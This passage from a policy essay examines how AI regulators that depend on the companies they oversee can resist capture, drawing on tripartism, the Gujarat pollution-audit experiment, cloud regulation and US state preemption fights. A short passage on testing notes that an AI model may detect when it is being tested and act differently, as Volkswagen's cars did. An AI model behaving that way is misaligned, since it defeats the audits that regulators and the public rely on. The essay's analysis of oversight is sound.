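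The courts' record partly supports them. Lin stopped the widest orders within four weeks, and the government obeyed her injunction. People outside an AI company rarely have such a quick way to reverse its decisions. Voters have since given Democrats control of Congress. Congress could try to narrow the 2018 law, although Trump could veto the change.

But Anthropic could afford to sue within ten days. A start-up whose survival depended on a Pentagon contract might have accepted the clause, and no court would have reviewed it. The courts also protected Anthropic's right to object without deciding whether its objections were justified. Neither ruling stops the Pentagon from using another company's model for the kinds of surveillance Anthropic refused to support, if the Pentagon's lawyers consider them lawful. Voters would have trouble judging such a programme because it would probably be secret.

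Markets were also a partial check. Having other customers helped Anthropic survive a break with its government, which a company with only one large buyer might not have survived. But the market also gave the Pentagon a replacement supplier within hours, so it did much less to protect the limits than to protect the company.

The reply is therefore a good reason to prefer a state with independent courts to a company that answers mainly to its owners, but it is strongest for decisions that people can see and challenge. Trump and Hegseth announced their orders on social media, and Anthropic was in court ten days later. The NSA, however, made its request in private, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

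## Safeguards for regulators that depend on the companies they regulate

Courts can't review a request that nobody tells them about, and a lawsuit usually comes after an official has already given in. Governments can act earlier by protecting a regulator's aims, giving it better information and reducing the consequences of defying a supplier. Other industries have tried many of these safeguards, with mixed results.

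### Keeping some distance from the industry

An agency for frontier AI would be unusually exposed to capture. Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite studied 96 Australian business regulators in the 1980s and found that they were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies, covered a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to the same companies or hired many inspectors from the industry. An AI agency would probably meet all four conditions.

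*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, notes that inspectors may go easy on people they know, but that regular contact can also build trust and help both sides fix problems without going to court. Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating staff, limiting their discretion or overseeing several industries. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), warns that these measures also make useful cooperation harder.

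Limits on officials taking industry jobs have a similar drawback. Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) found that American utility commissioners in states with such limits were less likely to move to private companies afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms than commissioners in other states. The prospect of an industry job also doesn't always make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who left for law firms that defended companies against the commission had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show their skill, although there was some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

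A narrow limit therefore seems better than a broad one. The law could bar officials who rule on a developer's models from owning its shares while in office and from working for it for two years afterwards, but let junior engineers go to work for the developer at any time.

A less expensive safeguard is for an agency to publish whom its officials met, what they discussed and which documents the visitors left. Campaigners used such records to count how many of the European Commission's meetings on AI were with industry. But the records omit phone calls and dinners, and they don't restrain anyone unless someone has time to read them.

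An agency also needs money that its opponents can't easily cut. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve instead of requesting it from Congress every year. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024, but the next year Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. A compulsory levy on AI developers would also avoid yearly budget fights. But if the levy depended on the companies' revenue, the agency would lose income whenever its decisions hurt their sales.

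### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite's own remedy for capture is tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a third party alongside the agency and the company. The group gets three rights:

1. It sees all the information the regulator has.
2. It takes part when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Workplace safety offers a simple example. An elected union representative goes round the factory with the inspector, receives a copy of the report and can take the company to court if the inspector doesn't. Most Australian states have adopted this kind of reform with minor variations.

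Suppose an AI agency finds that a new model helps people break into computer systems, and privately agrees to let the company fix this after release. Under tripartism, a public-interest group would have read the test results and heard the agency agree to this, and it could ask a court to stop the release. The right to go to court is especially useful if the agency depends on the company, because the group can act when officials are afraid to.

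The watchdog group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could monitor the quality of cars, and that flour millers could monitor a cosy arrangement that kept wheat prices high. Insurers or banks that would have to pay for a model's failures might monitor AI in the same way.

But companies can capture a watchdog too, and they can also capture a second watchdog added to watch the first. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "contestable guardianship", in which many groups receive the information, and a group or leader who becomes too friendly with the industry can lose the seat to a rival. Groups that decline a seat can still have some influence. An Australian consumer federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. It sometimes turned down a seat but asked for the minutes, so the committee's members knew it might step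 in later.

Contestability would be harder to achieve in AI. Some safety organisations employ people from the companies they study or accept free access to their models, so a rival group may have the same ties. Sharing information widely can also be dangerous. If a test shows how to make a model help with a biological weapon, the agency can't send the details to forty campaign groups. It could share the details only with a few people who have security clearance, but a company could more easily win over a few people than forty groups.

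There is little evidence for tripartism. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate the subtle influence of interest groups, so giving such groups regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. For example, a group might threaten to sue mainly to attract donations, or it might wreck a sensible bargain in which the agency overlooks a paperwork violation and the company removes a danger that the law doesn't mention. Ayres and Braithwaite value such bargains enough to call some forms of capture desirable.

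A right to sue is of little use to a group that can't afford a lawyer. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, suggests paying fees for successful private prosecutions where regulators lack capacity. The American False Claims Act rewards people who sue companies for defrauding the government. After Congress strengthened it in the 1980s, many cases followed, mostly against defence contractors.

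### Auditors the company doesn't choose

Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

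The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed audit.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
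| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Independent measurements showed that 29% of ordinary audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For airborne particles, 59% of plants broke the limit, but ordinary audits reported that only 7% did, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013).

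Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to file a false reading. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking more honest firms. J-PAL, the research centre to which the experimenters belong, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that the plants' emissions then fell by 28%, mainly because the dirtiest plants improved.

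Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The regulator already punished the worst polluters when it had evidence, so plants had a reason to respond to honest audits. An agency that was afraid to punish anyone might have received better reports without any reduction in pollution.

The regulator's leaders approved a version of the reform in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. Software now assigns auditors at random. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price.

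### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who hopes to keep a client has the same conflict of interest as an auditor in Gujarat. Governments could copy much of the remedy used there by making developers pay into a common fund and having a public body assign the auditors.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would be a partial safeguard. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would regularly assess the largest frontier developers, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors a free market in such verifiers, each with its own track record. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

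But Gujarat's certified auditors also competed for business, and a track record of leniency helped them win it. If developers can choose their verifier, licensing may not be enough to prevent the same problem. The government would have to revoke the licences of lenient verifiers or, better, assign verifiers to developers itself.

Random assignment would also protect the public less in AI, because few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. More than 30 audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment each year. If only three organisations can test a model, and all of them hope for other work from its developer, it matters less which one the agency picks.

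AI audits would also have to be rechecked more often. In Gujarat, each reading had a 20% chance of being rechecked by a college, so an auditor who faked ten readings had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one rechecked. At that rate, an AI auditor who examines one model a year would face only a 20% chance, so the agency should recheck nearly every audit.

The biggest difference between pollution audits and AI audits is in what they measure. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, and even METR wasn't sure of its methods. Paying AI auditors more when a recheck matches their results could therefore backfire, because an auditor who found a danger that everyone else had missed would earn less. Rewards for accuracy make more sense for facts that others can verify, such as whether the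 company ran the tests it reported and whether it released the same model it had tested.

### Public experts, access and whistleblowers

Even when an audit is honest, the regulator needs staff who can understand it. Fifty engineers at $500,000 each would cost an agency $25 million a year, about 0.06% of the revenue of a developer that earns $40 billion. The total cost is a smaller obstacle than persuading a legislature to pay civil servants that much and keeping them once they have learned how to test frontier models.

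Universities could help, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But Marciniak points out that researchers without large amounts of computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier models. Cloud companies give some researchers free credits, which may steer their research towards topics that suit the companies' products.

Experts also need a legal right to examine the model, like the one the European Commission has under the AI Act. That right should cover the version customers use, because companies can prepare for a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers began to uncover the deception when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may detect a test even if nobody programmed it to.

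Regulators learn of some dangers only if an employee reports them. Ayres and Braithwaite describe safety directors at coal mines who took inspectors aside, showed them a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix, and asked them to insist on the repair. Friendly inspectors got more of these tips, so losing tips is another drawback of keeping regulators at a distance.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger. Employees may still stay silent if they own shares worth millions that would lose value when the news came out. A reward could encourage them to report. In a study of fraud at large American companies, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act often lets them share in the money recovered, compared with 14% in other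 industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. An AI company could break its safety promises without defrauding the government, so Congress would need to create a separate reward for reporting it.

### Being able to leave a supplier

Knowing about a danger doesn't help an agency if the consequences of acting would be too severe for it. In the enforcement model, safeguards can reduce *q*, the chance that a supplier withdraws, or *D*, the damage its withdrawal would do.

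An exit plan reduces the damage from depending on one supplier. The contract should require the supplier to hand over data in a usable format and keep the service running during a move. The agency should also practise moving, perhaps by running a small part of its benefit payments on another cloud for a weekend each year. Since January 2025, the EU has required banks to test their exit plans for critical technology suppliers.

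Suppose losing a supplier does damage of 2 a day, and the agency needs 200 days to replace it. *D* is then 400, as in the earlier example, and an agency that sees a 25% chance of withdrawal won't enforce a rule with a benefit of 100 and an ordinary cost of 20. If a tested plan cuts the move to 40 days, *D* falls to 80. Even if keeping the plan ready costs another 10, the expected cost is:

20 + 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 50

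The agency now enforces the rule. It would still enforce it if it thought the chance of withdrawal was 80%, which would make the expected cost 94.

A government can switch suppliers faster if a second one already runs part of the work. This helps most when the government wants to punish one company, as when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic. It is less reliable when a new safety rule burdens all the suppliers, since they may all object. Even then, each has a reason to stay and take the customers of any that leave. But two AI developers that rent computing from the same cloud company could both become unavailable if that company withdraws.

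Regulators that depend on a company also need a range of penalties. In their chapter *The Benign Big Gun*, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency with only one drastic power, such as closing a company, often can't use it, and the company knows this. They recommend a pyramid that starts with persuasion and rises through warning letters, fines and prosecution to the loss of a licence. A government that runs its tax system on a company's model can't easily order the company to withdraw the model, but it can fine the company without interrupting tax services.

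### The Vanderbilt plan for the cloud

Governments could also regulate the cloud business to make it harder for providers to lock in any customer. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint from Vanderbilt University, proposes American legislation to do this, including four measures that would help a regulator that depends on a cloud provider.

| Measure | What it would require | How it would help |
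|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | No company owns both a cloud business and the AI models or software that run on clouds | The cloud company has less reason to retaliate over a rule on models |
| Neutrality | Cloud companies serve all lawful customers and treat similar ones alike | Cutting off an agency as punishment would probably be illegal |
| Data portability | Customers can take their data elsewhere without a fee or undue delay | Leaving is cheaper |
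| Interoperability | Popular products from different clouds work together | An agency can spread its work over several clouds |

Structural separation is the most drastic of these safeguards. Amazon would have to sell or spin off its cloud business, and the two companies couldn't share staff or directors. Congress has imposed similar splits before. A 1906 law kept railways from owning coal mines, because a railway that sold coal could mistreat the other mines that needed its trains. Under Ramzanali's plan, an agency would decide which products belong on which side of the split. That would be a lot of work, since Amazon's cloud alone lists 356 products.

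Separating cloud businesses from their parent companies would reduce the chance of retaliation against a regulator more than the damage retaliation could do. A ministry that relied on Amazon's cloud would rely just as much on the independent company that took it over. That company would still earn money from AI developers, so it would have a reason to oppose rules that slowed them down. The plan also exempts computing that a company runs only for itself, so Google could build new data centres for its own models after giving up its cloud business.

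The plan would also have drawbacks. Cloud companies would have to pay to build and maintain the common interfaces, and they would probably pass some of that cost on to customers. The neutrality rule would ban free credits and discounts for committed spending, so universities would lose some of the computing power they now get cheaply. Britain's CMA had concluded that committed-spending discounts don't harm competition in their current form.

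The arguments for using one cloud or several are more evenly balanced on security. Ramzanali accepts that a big cloud may generally be more secure than systems customers build themselves, and a government that uses several clouds has more connections to defend. But a widely used cloud is also an attractive target. After breaking into the software company SolarWinds, Russian hackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's cloud and reached networks at several federal departments, including Defense and the Treasury.

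Breaking up the companies could also lose some benefits of scale. Google can design its chips, data centres and models to suit each other, and it can use profits from one business to pay for another. Marciniak, a critic of the companies' power, accepts that this integration can lower costs and make the service more coherent. Ramzanali replies that shareholders might gain from a split, because some investors think the parts would be worth more separately. That may be true, but it doesn't address what engineers or customers would lose.

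Portability and neutrality therefore look like better first steps than separation. They address the agency's main fears, that it can't leave its supplier and that the supplier might cut it off. Congress could also reverse them more easily than separation if they failed.

Ramzanali also proposes naming the cloud as critical infrastructure, which would let the government use the Defense Production Act to reserve computing capacity for defence. This carries the opposite danger, that the government could coerce the companies. Hegseth had threatened to use the same law to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's limits on its use.

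### Public computing and the courts

A government can further reduce its dependence by owning some computers. Testing models takes far less computing power than training them. Renting 1,000 AI chips for a year at $2 per chip per hour costs about $17.5 million, so a large country could easily afford to buy a similar number. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has more than 5,000. An agency could use such machines to test open-weight models or to keep its most important services running in an emergency.

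An agency that uses public computers still depends on chip makers. Isambard-AI, for example, runs on Nvidia's chips. The computers also become outdated within a few years, and a legislature that paid for them once may not pay again. To test a closed model on them, the agency would need a copy from the developer, which would worry about the copy being stolen.

Courts can help when an agency is afraid to act. A person harmed by a model can sue without asking the agency, and the judge doesn't negotiate the government's contracts with the developer. But developers can't pay for a disaster that costs more than they are worth. American nuclear law partly deals with this problem by making all reactor owners contribute when the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.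 But the nuclear law also caps what the industry has to pay, and AI companies would surely ask for a cap too.

### Why several regulators are harder to capture

If several agencies can each investigate a company, it has to win over all of them. In the example based on Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress had to offer a single agency at least 80 to reveal a secret worth 100 to the firm. Now suppose two agencies both have the proof, and Congress offers 45 to whichever reports it first. The firm must give each agency's officials at least 45 to keep quiet. Since a fifth of the money disappears on the way, this costs:

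2 × 45 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5

That is more than the secret is worth, so the firm gives up, even though Congress offers little more than half as much as before. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort made a more general argument for separating regulators in a 1999 paper.

Having several agencies protects less against capture if the same pressure reaches all of them. If each of five agencies has a 40% chance of being captured, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five are captured is only about 1%. But the agencies may read the same industry-funded research, and they may all run on Microsoft's software, which would make them more likely to be captured together.

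Having several regulators protects the public only if a company must satisfy all of them and cannot choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks could to some extent choose their federal supervisor by changing their legal form, and supervisors were funded by fees from the banks they attracted. In 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the crisis.

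### The dispute over state AI laws

The United States already has overlapping AI regulators, because states can pass their own laws. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to change this. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act.

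The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override those laws but had not done so by late November.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it but before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The state may have had other reasons for the change, but the case suggests that a single state is an unreliable backup when a company and the federal government both oppose it.

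Supporters of a national rule reasonably object to each state setting its own. If ten states each required a different $2 million audit of the same model, a developer would spend $20 million on audits that found much the same thing. Google could afford this, but a small competitor might not. A model also works the same way in every state, so a strict law in California can affect people in Ohio who have no vote there. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

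But a national rule gives the industry one place to concentrate its lobbying, and if the rule is weak, no state can make up for it. One cautionary example is a federal exemption from state mortgage laws that covered national banks from 2004. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (2019) found that those banks then made significantly more loans with penalties for early repayment than lenders still subject to the state laws did. Some competitors outside the exemption responded with other risky loans.

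Proposals in Congress have shifted towards leaving states more power over AI. A June draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy. In November the bill's leading Democrat, Lori Trahan, went further and called for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal standard but keep stricter ones in force.

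It isn't always obvious which law is stricter. A state might require an audit every six months by a firm the developer chooses, while federal law requires one a year by a firm the government assigns. The Gujarat results support the federal version, but a court could easily decide that more audits mean more protection.

Congress could avoid much of this conflict by writing one set of rules and letting many authorities enforce them. After the financial crisis, it let state attorneys general enforce some federal consumer protection rules against banks. A similar AI law would require only one audit and one incident report. If a federal agency held back for fear of losing a supplier, California or New York could still sue the company. But more enforcers wouldn't help much if the rules were bad, so states would also need some freedom to go beyond them.

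None of this is likely to happen quickly. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) predict in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. A bill that let states keep stricter laws would need Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
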